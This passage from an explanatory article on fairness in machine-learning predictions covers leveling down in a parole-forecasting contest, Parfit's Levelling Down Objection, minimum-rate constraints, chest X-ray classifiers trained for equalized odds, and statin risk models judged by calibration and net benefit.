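The differences between the best scores are within the margin of error, so flagging nobody was about as good as a careful correction. This was also true where fairness was a bigger problem. When Mohler and Porter lowered the threshold to 0.3, the linear regression wrongly flagged 49 percent of Black and 35 percent of white parolees without a new arrest, and its score fell to 0.702. The correction brought it back to 0.795, and flagging nobody gave 0.798.

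They used the trick in their own entry for women, which placed first, third and second in the three rounds. Their entry for men didn't use it and never placed in the top five for fairness. In *New paper*, Wheeler (2022) reports that he and a colleague won prizes the same way, and comments that with fairness penalties "you sometimes have to be careful what you wish for".

By the contest's measure, nobody was leveled down, because false positive rates fell to zero for everyone, but the forecasts no longer flagged anyone. Mohler and Porter call such a solution useless in practice, since the scores are meant to find people who need more support or some other intervention. Using full equalized odds in the formula wouldn't have helped, because a model that flags nobody satisfies that too. They suggest publishing accuracy and both error rates, which would have exposed the trick immediately.

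### Is there anything good about leveling down?

Philosophers were arguing about leveling down well before this. Parfit named the Levelling Down Objection in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (1995). The objection targets the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. On that view, any change that removes an inequality makes things better in at least one way.

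Parfit imagines that half of all people are born blind, and that a surgeon could give each of them one eye from someone who can see. He was inclined to think the transplants would be justified. But the view also implies that it would be in one way better to blind the sighted and give their eyes to nobody, which many people find impossible to believe.

Egalitarians often reply that they care about well-being too, so they would never recommend blinding anyone. Parfit agrees that they wouldn't, but thinks this doesn't answer the objection, which is that blinding the sighted would not be good in any way, even one that other considerations outweigh.

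Parfit describes two positions that escape the levelling-down objection. One treats equality as a matter of justice in how people act, not as a good feature of outcomes. Someone who is worse off through no fault of their own may have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. The other, which he calls the Priority View, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

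In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin defends equality by attacking the principle behind the levelling down objection, which he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. According to Ramsay (2005), in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, Temkin argues that the Slogan would also rule out values such as freedom, rights and desert. Ramsay disagrees, arguing that freedom and rights, for instance, can be explained by what they do for people. Temkin also presents Ingmar Persson's argument that the Priority View conflicts with the spirit of the Slogan too. If so, the objection gives no reason to prefer the Priority View to equality.

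The hospital can decide without settling this dispute. Even someone who values equal detection rates in themselves would have to think they outweigh 10 missed cancers to justify the second step. Only a person who cared about nothing but equality would be sure to take it. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default" because developers reach it by choosing a convenient measure, not because they are strict egalitarians.

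A better defense is that leveling down may do some good indirectly. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that inequality can be bad in different ways, one of which might be that it marks some people as inferior. But leveling down can also mark people as inferior. Mittelstadt and colleagues recall that Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools when it had to desegregate them, and that the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it also made plain that the city would rather have no pools than integrated ones.

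Mittelstadt and colleagues' best example on the other side comes from Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. They suggest that a developer could likewise limit a model's performance for the majority, so that the model would not sell until it worked for everyone.

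This is close to the incentive argument that Hardt and colleagues made about lending. In the meantime, however, a lender under equalized odds loses profit, while in cancer screening much of the harm falls on patients whose cancers are missed. Benton County's measure was also temporary and public, whereas fairness software usually levels down without anyone noticing. A regulator that refused to approve the model would put similar pressure on the developer without making any hospital use a deliberately worsened version.

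### When follow-up scans are scarce

The hospital in the example can scan everyone it flags. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) examines what changes when capacity is fixed. More scans for one group then mean fewer for another, so group B can benefit from scans that would otherwise have gone to group A.

They proved that if a decision maker with fixed capacity makes the harm to the worst-off group as small as possible, all groups end up with equal harm. Suppose the harm is the share of cancers missed, and one group has a higher share than the others. The hospital could lower that share by moving a few scans to the group from a better-served one, and it could keep doing this until the shares are equal. Under fixed capacity, a policy of helping the worst-off group therefore leads to equal opportunity, whereas leveling down would mean leaving scans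 unused.

Moving scans from group A to group B can still be a poor exchange. The original threshold flags 340 people, 180 in group A and 160 in group B. Giving group A the stricter threshold frees 55 scans but misses 10 more cancers. In group B, 145 additional scans found 10 cancers, so at that average rate 55 would find about 4. The hospital would find about six fewer cancers in total, and the true positive rates would be closer but still unequal, at 80 and about 74 percent.

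To defend this, one would have to count a cancer found in group B as more than two and a half times as important as one found in group A. The Priority View doesn't obviously support that, because it is about individuals, and a patient whose cancer goes undetected is as badly off in one group as in the other. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that an earlier proposal to help the worst-off group first didn't discuss why such a rule should apply to groups. A hospital might have a reason, for instance if patients in group B also get worse treatment once diagnosed, but it would need to state it.

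The proof doesn't extend to equalized odds because it covers a single harm that shrinks as the hospital flags more people. Equalized odds also involves false positives, which increase as more people are flagged. In the example, the hospital would need 305 scans in group A under equalized odds to find the same 80 cancers it would find with 125 under equal opportunity. The extra 180 scans are hardest to justify when scans are scarce.

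The loss from enforcing equal opportunity is often smaller than in this example. On six standard datasets, Goethals and colleagues found that it lowered precision (another name for positive predictive value) by between 0 and 1.4 percentage points, averaged over all levels of capacity. The loss grew when they added noise to only the disadvantaged group's data, which makes the model worse for that group. They also point out that a hospital can buy more capacity and direct it to the worst-off group, which is often politically easier than taking scans away from anyone.

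### A minimum instead of equality

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with what they call a minimum rate constraint. Each group must reach some minimum, for example a true positive rate of 80 percent, and differences above the minimum don't matter. If $H_g$ is the harm to group $g$, such as the share of its cancers that the model misses, the developer looks for the most accurate classifier with

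$$H_g \le h \quad \text{for every group } g$$

where $h$ is the largest harm that anyone should accept. With $h$ at 20 percent, the hospital lowers the threshold for group B and can leave group A where it was. It finds 170 cancers instead of 160, and a gap of 10 percentage points remains.

They tested the idea on the Adult dataset by gradually raising the minimum share of each sex that the model had to select. The share of women selected rose until it matched the share of men, and then both rose together. Under ordinary demographic parity, the share of men fell instead. They saw the same contrast with true negative rates. For a gap of a given size, the minimum usually produces a less accurate model, because it gives up changes in the advantaged group that would narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy. They measured these results on the training data and warn that results on new data would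 be noisier.

Setting a minimum also requires several decisions, including which measure to use. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* notes that "leveling up" covers as many criteria as there are measures. In the example, lowering the threshold for group B raises its false positive rate from 10 to 25 percent, making B the worst-off group by that measure. A hospital that also required a specificity of at least 80 percent in every group couldn't make this change.

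Someone also has to choose the minimum true positive rate. A model can meet any minimum by flagging everybody, so a high one can harm people through needless scans and treatment. Goethals and colleagues think this choice is manageable, since doctors and developers already have to agree on an acceptable sensitivity for a screening test as a whole.

Another weakness is that the minimum still allows group A's true positive rate to fall to that level. The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 people in group A correctly at its original threshold and 935 at the stricter one, because it raises fewer false alarms. A developer who looked for the most accurate model with a true positive rate of at least 80 percent would therefore choose the stricter threshold and still miss the 10 cancers.

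*OxonFair* (2024), a later toolkit, has a setting for this problem that forces the model to level up and can stop it from lowering a group's rate. It can also enforce minimum rates directly. One demonstration on a set of skin images requires a true positive rate of at least 70 percent for every group.

Other recent work compares each group with how it would have done without the correction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping equality as the aim but adding a baseline for each group, which makes leveling down impossible. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tests fairness methods against a similar condition, that no group may have a higher risk under the corrected model than under the original one.

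"Risk" here means expected error, so whether the hospital follows the rule depends on how one weights different errors. If all errors count equally, even the hospital's first step breaks the rule, because the lower threshold reduces the number of correct predictions in group B from 880 to 755. But if a missed cancer counts for more than 13.5 false alarms, the same step satisfies the rule. Minimax fairness also depends on how errors are weighted. Measured by plain accuracy, the hospital's best option for group B in this example is to flag nobody, which raises the group's accuracy from 88 to 90 percent.

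These methods usually require data on which group each person belongs to. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a method that works without this data. It learns how to divide people into subsets and uses a separate model for each. On all the datasets tested, no group would have done better with a single model for everyone or with another group's model.

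## Chest X-rays: models trained to satisfy equalized odds

Moving a threshold doesn't change a model's scores. Developers can also build the fairness requirement into training, hoping the model will learn scores that work equally well for every group. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on about 600,000 images. The models reached equal error rates, but only by getting worse for every group. Later studies report much smaller losses, partly because they used weaker fairness requirements.

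### The 2022 comparison

The images came from two public collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. Zhang and colleagues grouped patients by sex, self-reported race and ethnicity (white, Black or other), and age (four bands from 18–40 to over 80). They trained separate models to recognize fractures, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and "No Finding", which means the image shows no disease.

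In the "No Finding" task, healthy patients are the positive class. The true positive rate is the share of healthy patients the model labels healthy, and the false positive rate is the share of ill patients it labels healthy. Labeling an ill patient healthy is the more dangerous mistake because it may delay treatment. The results below are for this task in MIMIC-CXR, which Zhang and colleagues considered representative of the rest.

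They compared ten ways of training a model:

- Three were baselines. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all patients. Balanced training does the same, but repeats images from smaller groups until every group counts equally. Stratified training gives each group its own model.
- Four aimed at equalized odds. Two of them penalize differences between the groups' scores. A third trains a second network to guess a patient's group from the score and the diagnosis, and trains the model to defeat it. The fourth treats equal error rates as a constraint.
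- Three aimed to help whichever patients the model served worst. One gives more weight to groups with higher error, and the other two give more weight to individual images that the model gets wrong.

### How a penalty works

Let $S$ be the score, $Y$ the recorded diagnosis and $G$ the group. The two methods that penalize score differences minimize

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{g}\sum_{y} D\bigl(P(S \mid Y=y,\,G=g),\;P(S \mid Y=y)\bigr)$$

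where $D$ measures how far the scores of one group's patients are from the scores of all patients with the same diagnosis. One method compares only the average scores, and the other compares the whole distributions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. At zero, both methods are the same as balanced training.

Suppose healthy patients have an average score of 0.8 in one group and 0.7 in another. The model can reduce the penalty by getting better at recognizing healthy patients in the second group. But it can also do so by making less confident predictions for everyone, which pulls both averages toward the middle. If it gave every patient the same score, the penalty would be zero. Only the prediction error discourages this, and it has little weight when $\lambda$ is high.

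### What the penalties did

Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on the two penalties and the adversarial method step by step. At high weights, the gaps in true positive rate and specificity between racial and ethnic groups disappeared, so the models satisfied equalized odds. But the models became much worse at telling healthy patients from ill ones, and their calibration declined.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well a score separates two kinds of patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive patient scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At high weights, the AUROC fell substantially in every group. No group did better overall at any weight. When a group's true positive rate rose, its specificity fell correspondingly.

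In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings by the AUROC of the worst-served group. This favored low penalties, so the equalized odds methods did little to close the gaps. No method, including the three designed to help the worst-served group, significantly outperformed balanced training for that group on any measure. Balanced training sometimes did better than ordinary or stratified training.

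### Moving along a curve and lowering it

Two changes can bring error rates together. A group can move to another point on its ROC curve, which trades one kind of error for the other and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Or the curve can drop, so that the group gets more errors of one kind without fewer of the other. In the 2022 study, the matching changes in the models' true positive rate and specificity were movements along the curves, but the fall in AUROC means that the curves also dropped.

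Adjusting the decision thresholds might have been enough to equalize error rates between Black and white patients. With ordinary training, the model cleared a larger share of Black patients than of white patients, both among the healthy and among the ill. The AUROC did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Suppose the model clears 80 percent of healthy and 30 percent of ill Black patients, compared with 70 percent of healthy and 20 percent of ill white patients. Suppose also that both groups have the same ROC curve. Raising the threshold for clearing Black patients could then match their rates to those of white patients. Fewer ill Black patients would go untreated, though more healthy ones would get an unnecessary second look, and nothing would change for white patients. This would help the group with the worse false positive rate (the share of ill patients cleared) without leveling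 anyone down.

So some of the damage at high weights probably came from the training methods rather than from equalized odds itself. Zhang and colleagues left post-processing for future work. Cruz and Hardt later found that post-processing did at least as well as training-time methods, though they tested only on survey data.

As in the debate about bail, separate thresholds would mean treating people with the same score differently. The calibration curves of Black and white patients did not differ significantly, so a given score meant roughly the same thing for both. One would also expect calibrated scores to produce the original gap, because 44 percent of Black patients' images had the "No Finding" label, compared with 35 percent of white patients'.

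Age is a harder case because every model had a clearly lower AUROC for older patients, and no threshold can lift a group above its own ROC curve. Without improving the scores for older patients, a developer could equalize both error rates across age groups only by making predictions for younger patients worse.

### Labels that were often wrong

Some of the age gap may come from the labels rather than the model. A rule-based program labeled these hundreds of thousands of images by searching radiologists' reports for certain phrases, and nobody diagnosed the images specifically for research.

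To check the program, a radiologist on the team read 1,200 reports that it had labeled "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group. The label was right only 64.1 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did by age. It was highest for patients aged 18–40 and lowest for those over 80.

The radiologist read the reports without seeing the images, so the check could not catch mistakes in the original reports. It also left out patients whom the program had wrongly labeled as ill. The age difference doesn't prove that the program handled older patients' reports less well. Only 23 percent of images in the oldest group had the "No Finding" label, compared with 63 percent in the youngest. Even if the program had the same error rates at every age, it would be wrong more often when it called someone healthy in a group with fewer healthy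 patients.

The "No Finding" labels were least reliable for the oldest patients, and measured performance was also worst for this group. If a developer equalizes error rates against these labels, younger patients may get worse predictions to close a gap that is partly due to errors in the labels.

### Why some groups have lower curves

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, explain the other reasons why a model can do worse for one group. They use a standard result that splits a model's expected squared error into three parts:

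$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible error}$$

Bias is how far the model's average prediction, over many possible training sets, is from the best possible one. It can be high for a small group if the model is too simple to fit everyone and training favors the majority. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another, which is a problem when a flexible model is trained on few patients from a group. Irreducible error remains with unlimited data and an ideal model, because the image doesn't fully determine the diagnosis.

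The third part can also differ between groups. Petersen and colleagues discuss chest X-ray experiments by Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained some models only on women. For pneumothorax and pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lungs), these models still did worse on women than on men. The gap was even larger when the training data had equal numbers of women and men. No disease clearly showed the opposite pattern. One possible explanation is that breast tissue obscures part of the chest in a frontal X-ray.

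Adding patients from a group doesn't always have the expected effect, either. In an earlier study of brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, Petersen and colleagues increased the share of women in a training set of fixed size. The model then performed slightly better for women, but also for men, even though it was trained on fewer of them. This can happen if one group's data are less noisy and the relationship between scan and disease is similar in both groups.

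A fairness constraint can therefore fix only some causes of unequal performance. Most of the remedies in the last column come from Petersen and colleagues.

| Why a group does worse | Can a constraint fix it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| A single threshold puts groups with similar curves at different points | Yes, by moving a group along its curve | Separate thresholds |
| The model is too simple and favors the majority | Partly, by shifting the compromise toward the smaller group | A more flexible model, separate models or balanced training data |
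| The model has seen too few patients from the group | Rarely | More data from that group, or a model less prone to overfitting |
| The disease is harder to see in the group's images | No | A different image or test |
| The labels are less accurate for the group | No, and it may do harm | Better labels |

It is often hard to know which row applies. Petersen and colleagues suggest adding training data gradually and watching how performance changes in each group. A group whose performance keeps improving needs more patients in the training data, while one whose performance levels off early may need different measurements. This test works only if the labels are right, so they recommend checking those first.

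They also give an encouraging example from dermatology. Daneshjou and colleagues retrained skin disease models on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, which raised the lower curve and greatly reduced the differences in performance between skin colors.

### Minimax fairness and its weaknesses

Since equalizing error rates can mean making everyone worse off, Zhang and colleagues favor minimax fairness for clinical models. If $\varepsilon_g(h)$ is the error of model $h$ in group $g$, the minimax model is

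$$h^* = \arg\min_{h}\,\max_{g}\,\varepsilon_g(h)$$

That is, its highest group error is as low as possible. Nobody knows how low that error can go, so in practice researchers call one model fairer than another if its highest group error is lower.

Suppose one model has error rates of 10 and 20 percent in two groups, a second has 19 percent in both, and a third has 5 and 18 percent. Requiring equal error rates selects the second model, while minimax fairness selects the third, which has the lowest error rate in both groups. Minimax fairness also avoids the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, because it doesn't require any metric to be equal across groups.

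But minimax fairness depends only on the worst-served group, so error rates of 10 and 20 percent in two groups count as no better than 20 and 20 percent. It therefore doesn't rule out leveling down. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues also require that no group could do better without another doing worse (Pareto optimality). Even with that condition, minimax fairness allows a large loss in one group for a tiny gain in the worst-served one.

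It also works badly when the worst-served group has a harder task or worse labels. A training method that gives more weight to groups with higher error will then concentrate on images the model can learn little from. Petersen and colleagues think this helps explain why such methods have had little success in medicine.

Finally, as in cancer screening, the choice of error matters. A developer who uses AUROC, as Zhang and colleagues did to select their models, may not notice that a single threshold clears more ill patients in one group than in another.

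Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, found that developers can get some of the benefit by changing how they select a model, without a special training method. They tested 11 training methods on ten medical image datasets, including MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and trained over 7,000 models. No method was significantly better than ordinary training at raising the worst-served group's AUROC or narrowing the gap between groups. But when they selected the ordinarily trained, Pareto-optimal model with the best AUROC for the worst-served group, instead of the one with the best overall AUROC, that group did significantly better. Overall AUROC was not significantly lower.

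The method that ranked highest for the worst-served group improved results for all groups, but sometimes widened the gap between them. Zong and colleagues suggest that whether this is fairer depends on the use. They would prioritize minimax fairness in diagnosis, where helping one patient needn't harm another, and equality when groups compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds. The two aims may coincide when the number of beds is fixed, as Goethals and colleagues proved for a single kind of harm.

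### Later results with smaller losses

Three later studies seem to contradict the 2022 result. The first is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper. In that study, the share of cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) cases that ordinary models missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Some fairness methods closed this gap while the AUROC stayed about the same.

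But Yang and colleagues compared only one error rate for each task, the rate at which ill patients go undiagnosed. Equalizing that rate across groups achieves equal opportunity, not equalized odds, and a model can often do it by moving groups along their ROC curves. For "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration. They also had lower average precision, so their positive predictions were less reliable.

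In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) aimed for full equalized odds. They trained models so that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the network's internal representation of the image would have the same distribution for women and men. If it does, the score distributions and error rates must match too. To make the task harder, they removed half of the positive images of women from CheXpert, which created a large difference in base rates.

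For edema (fluid in the lungs), the equalized odds gap between women and men fell from 0.10 to 0.02 and the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.83. For cardiomegaly, the gap fell from 0.09 to 0.01 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.84. Calibration worsened more than AUROC did. For edema, the difference between women and men in calibration error (the distance between the average score and the actual share of cases) rose from 0.01 to 0.07.

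So equalizing both error rates doesn't always lower the curves much. Parikh and colleagues compared only two groups, and ordinary training had left a moderate gap between them. They also describe a less visible problem, which arises when ill women tend to have a milder form of a disease than ill men. The method has to give both the same range of scores, so a given score stands for different degrees of illness in women and men.

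The third study is Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, which introduces a different kind of penalty. In each small batch of training images, their method looks across all age, race and sex groups for the one whose patients with a disease have the lowest average score. It then penalizes the model if those patients don't score clearly higher than the patients without the disease. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores before the model converts them to probabilities, the penalty is

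$$\max\Bigl(0,\;\log \sum_{i\,\text{without disease}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{with disease, worst group}} e^{\,s_i - s_j}\Bigr)$$

A second penalty does the same for the group whose patients without the disease have the highest average score.

The penalties in the 2022 study fell to zero if every patient got the same score. This penalty doesn't, except in a batch with only one pair of patients to compare. The model can avoid it only by separating the worst-served group's patients from the others, which should raise that group's curve. In this respect the method is closer to minimax fairness than to equalized odds, despite its name.

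Kurian and colleagues tested it on 82,282 images from MIMIC-CXR. Their measure of the gap is

$$1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min_g \mathrm{TPR}_g}{\max_g \mathrm{TPR}_g}+\frac{\min_g \mathrm{FPR}_g}{\max_g \mathrm{FPR}_g}\right)$$

averaged over age, race and sex. It fell by half, from 0.254 to 0.127, while the AUROC fell by only 0.007 from 0.749. On 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma, the gap fell from 0.354 to 0.226 and the AUROC by 0.006.

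A measure based on ratios can improve even if no group does better. Suppose two groups have the same true positive rate and false positive rates of 5 and 10 percent. If the false positive rates rise to 15 and 20 percent, the measure improves from 0.25 to 0.125, although the groups are still 5 points apart and both have more false alarms. This probably doesn't explain all of the reported improvement, because a second measure based on true positive rates and specificity also improved. But Kurian and colleagues don't report error rates for individual groups, so it isn't clear whether results got better for the worst-served patients or worse for the others.

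The new penalty is also not the only reason for the small drop in AUROC. The adversarial method that Zhang and colleagues tested reduced the gap to 0.154 in the same experiment and lowered the AUROC by 0.010. Both methods stopped well short of equality. Kurian and colleagues chose the penalty's weight to balance fairness against AUROC, and found on the glaucoma data that higher weights narrowed the gap further but lowered the AUROC. Zhang and colleagues saw the worst damage where the gaps closed completely.

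The two experiments also differed in that Kurian and colleagues included only patients with at least one of three conditions, so their model never had to tell ill patients from healthy ones. They didn't compare their method with plain balanced training, which no method had beaten in 2022, and they report neither calibration nor results from another hospital. Their result is good evidence that developers can narrow the gaps considerably with a small average loss in performance, but it doesn't overturn the finding that closing the gaps completely can make a model worse for everyone.

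Researchers report similar success with other new methods. *Stride-Net* (2026), for example, reports fairer results across racial groups on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert with no loss of accuracy. Zong and colleagues warn that success on one or two datasets often doesn't carry over to others. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using seven image datasets, two of them of skin disease. Most fairness methods did not clearly beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Training on altered copies of the images, such as copies with changed colors or angles, often improved both fairness and accuracy.

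### From one hospital to another

Hospitals often use models trained on another hospital's patients. Yang and colleagues checked whether models that are fair in one setting stay fair in another. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on X-rays from five other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam.

Models with a higher AUROC in Boston usually had a higher AUROC elsewhere too, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable predictor of fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a way of grouping patients. In five of them, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

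For example, Yang and colleagues trained one model on CheXpert to recognize "No Finding", and it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a significant gap of 3.2 points, with ill women wrongly cleared more often.

Parikh and colleagues prove that if two hospitals differ only in how common a disease is in each group, a model whose scores satisfy equalized odds in one also satisfies it in the other. Equalized odds compares patients who have the same diagnosis, so it doesn't matter how many of them there are. The same result doesn't hold for demographic parity. But real hospitals also differ in their equipment, in how ill their patients are and in how they record diagnoses. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in the images themselves, even between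 patients of the same group.

They then asked how a developer who has data from only one hospital should choose a model for others. Choosing the model whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' age, sex and race worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap at that hospital. Yang and colleagues think that such information can serve as a shortcut. If a disease is more common in older patients at one hospital, a model may treat signs of age as signs of the disease, which can fail at another hospital.

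Parikh and colleagues object to removing all group information from a model's representation. Without it, the model must flag the same share of each group, which generally makes the error rates unequal when base rates differ. In census data from the Netherlands, removing all of it widened the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. On the chest X-rays, doing so narrowed the gap, but by less than their equalized odds method did. They suspect that earlier successes came from methods that removed only part of the information, and they recommend keeping as much as accurate prediction needs.

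The two positions differ little in practice, because Yang and colleagues considered only models that were still accurate. Neither approach guarantees equal error rates at a new hospital, so the hospital has to measure them on its own patients. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test their models on outside data before selling them.

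## Statin prescribing: equal error rates against treatment guidelines

The hospital in the cancer example had to decide for itself how many false alarms to accept for each cancer it found. For statins, which lower cholesterol, American doctors have a national guideline with fixed cut-offs. Doctors estimate a healthy patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease. Under the 2019 version of the guideline, they should consider a statin if that risk is above 7.5 percent, and high-intensity treatment if it is above 20 percent.

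The lower cut-off is a risk at which an expert committee judged that the benefits of a statin outweigh its harms, such as a higher chance of diabetes. A "positive" is a patient whose score is above the cut-off, and a false positive is one who would not have had a heart attack or stroke even without a statin. Treating such a patient isn't necessarily a mistake. Of 1,000 people with a risk of exactly 7.5 percent, about 925 will have no heart attack or stroke, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

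### When a score of 7.5 percent means something else

The cut-off works as intended only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose patients who score 7.5 percent really have a 10 percent risk in one group and a 6 percent risk in another. A patient in the first group with a 9 percent risk then goes untreated, while one in the second group with a 7 percent risk gets a statin. Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, use this example to introduce a measure they call threshold calibration error:

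$$\mathrm{TCE} = t - g(t)$$

Here $t$ is the cut-off and $g(t)$ is the actual risk of patients whose score is $t$. The error is −2.5 percentage points in the first group, where the model underestimates risk, and +1.5 points in the second, where it overestimates risk.

They tested how a fairness constraint affects this error, using six long-running US heart studies. The data covered 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no heart disease and took no statins at the start. Within ten years, about 5.7 percent of Black women, 6.0 percent of other women, 8.2 percent of Black men and 10.4 percent of other men had an event. They compared three versions of a risk model:

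- The unconstrained model is an ordinary logistic regression. It uses age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking and body mass index.
- The recalibrated model adds a correction for each group, learned from people the first model had not seen. If members of a group who scored 7.5 percent turned out to have a 10 percent risk, their score becomes 10 percent. This is group recalibration.
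- The equalized odds model has a penalty during training for differences between the groups' true and false positive rates at the two cut-offs.

| | Unconstrained | Recalibrated by group | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Actual risk at a score of 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |

The penalty brought the error rates closer together without making them equal. At the 7.5 percent cut-off, the standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The model also ranked patients almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.822 instead of 0.827. But its scores no longer meant what they said. Doctors who followed the guideline would give statins to people with a risk of only about 4 percent, and would not consider high-intensity treatment for some people with a risk of 30 or 40 percent. (The 43.6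 percent is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 33 to 54 percent.)

The penalty probably explains this pattern. If every patient scored between 7.5 and 20 percent, all groups would have true and false positive rates of 100 percent at the lower cut-off and zero at the upper one. Error rates would be equal across groups, but the scores would be useless for choosing a treatment. The model seems to have moved scores partly towards this range, overestimating low risks and underestimating high ones.

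Enforcing equalized odds also made the same score mean different things in different groups. The standard deviation of the groups' actual risks rose from 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points at a score of 7.5 percent, and from 1.6 to 3.9 points at a score of 20 percent. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable because calibration and equalized odds have been proven to conflict. That conflict does not explain the larger error that all groups shared, so a better method might avoid some of it. Models without a fairness constraint can also have scores that mean different things in different groups. An earlier revision of the official risk equations had standard deviations of 1.8 and 5.3 points at those scores, larger than those of the equalized odds model.

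Group recalibration made the scores more accurate for every group at the lower cut-off. But the standard deviation of the groups' false negative rates (the shares of people with an event whom the model would leave untreated) rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at error rates would conclude that the model had become less fair, even though doctors using it would now treat every group at nearly the same risk.

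At the 20 percent cut-off, recalibration made the scores less accurate for some groups. Among Black men with that score, the actual risk was about 17 percent before recalibration and 27 percent after. Foryciarz and colleagues suspect they had too little data, since the correction relied on only 2,562 people, few of them at high risk. Recalibrating a small group can therefore do harm, and they suggest leaving a model alone if its calibration is already acceptable.

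Post-processing would not avoid the conflict with the guideline, because doctors would have to use a different cut-off for each group.

### Net benefit

Calibration error doesn't show how much harm a model does. Net benefit is a measure that counts the patients a model rightly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects needlessly. If $p$ is the base rate and $t$ is the risk at which treatment is just worthwhile, then

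$$\text{net benefit} = p\,\mathrm{TPR} - (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor comes from the cut-off. Someone who would treat at a risk of 7.5 percent accepts 92.5 needless treatments for every 7.5 useful ones, so a needless treatment counts about 0.081 times as much as a useful one (7.5/92.5).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people will have an event, and a model selects 80 of them along with 300 of the other 900. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.081, or about 0.056, which is equivalent to finding 56 of the 100 people with no needless treatment. If a developer raises this group's threshold to match another group's error rates, and the model then selects 70 of the 100 and 225 of the 900, the net benefit falls to about 0.052. It falls because missing 10 more people who will have an event outweighs sparing 75 others needless treatment. Accuracy still rises, from 680 correct predictions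 to 745.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, adapted this measure to statins. From trial results, they estimated that a moderate-intensity statin lowers a patient's ten-year risk by 27.5 percent, and they assumed that its harm is the same for everyone. If treatment just breaks even at a risk of 7.5 percent, that harm must equal 0.275 × 7.5, or about 2.1 events per 100 patients. For a patient with risk $s$, the expected gain is then

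$$0.275\,(s - 0.075)$$

Dividing the total gain of everyone treated by the size of the whole population gives the earlier formula multiplied by a constant, so both versions rank models in the same order. Patients who scored 7.5 percent in the equalized odds model of Foryciarz and colleagues had a 4.2 percent risk. By this measure, treating 1,000 of them would prevent about 12 events and do as much harm as 21 events.

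### What fairness penalties did to net benefit

Pfohl and colleagues trained models on insurance claims from 5.8 million patients. They tried a separate model for each group, penalties for unequal performance, and training that focused on the worst-served group. None of these consistently gave every group more net benefit than a single ordinary model trained on everyone. The same was true when they grouped patients by illness, such as diabetes or chronic kidney disease, instead of by race, ethnicity and sex.

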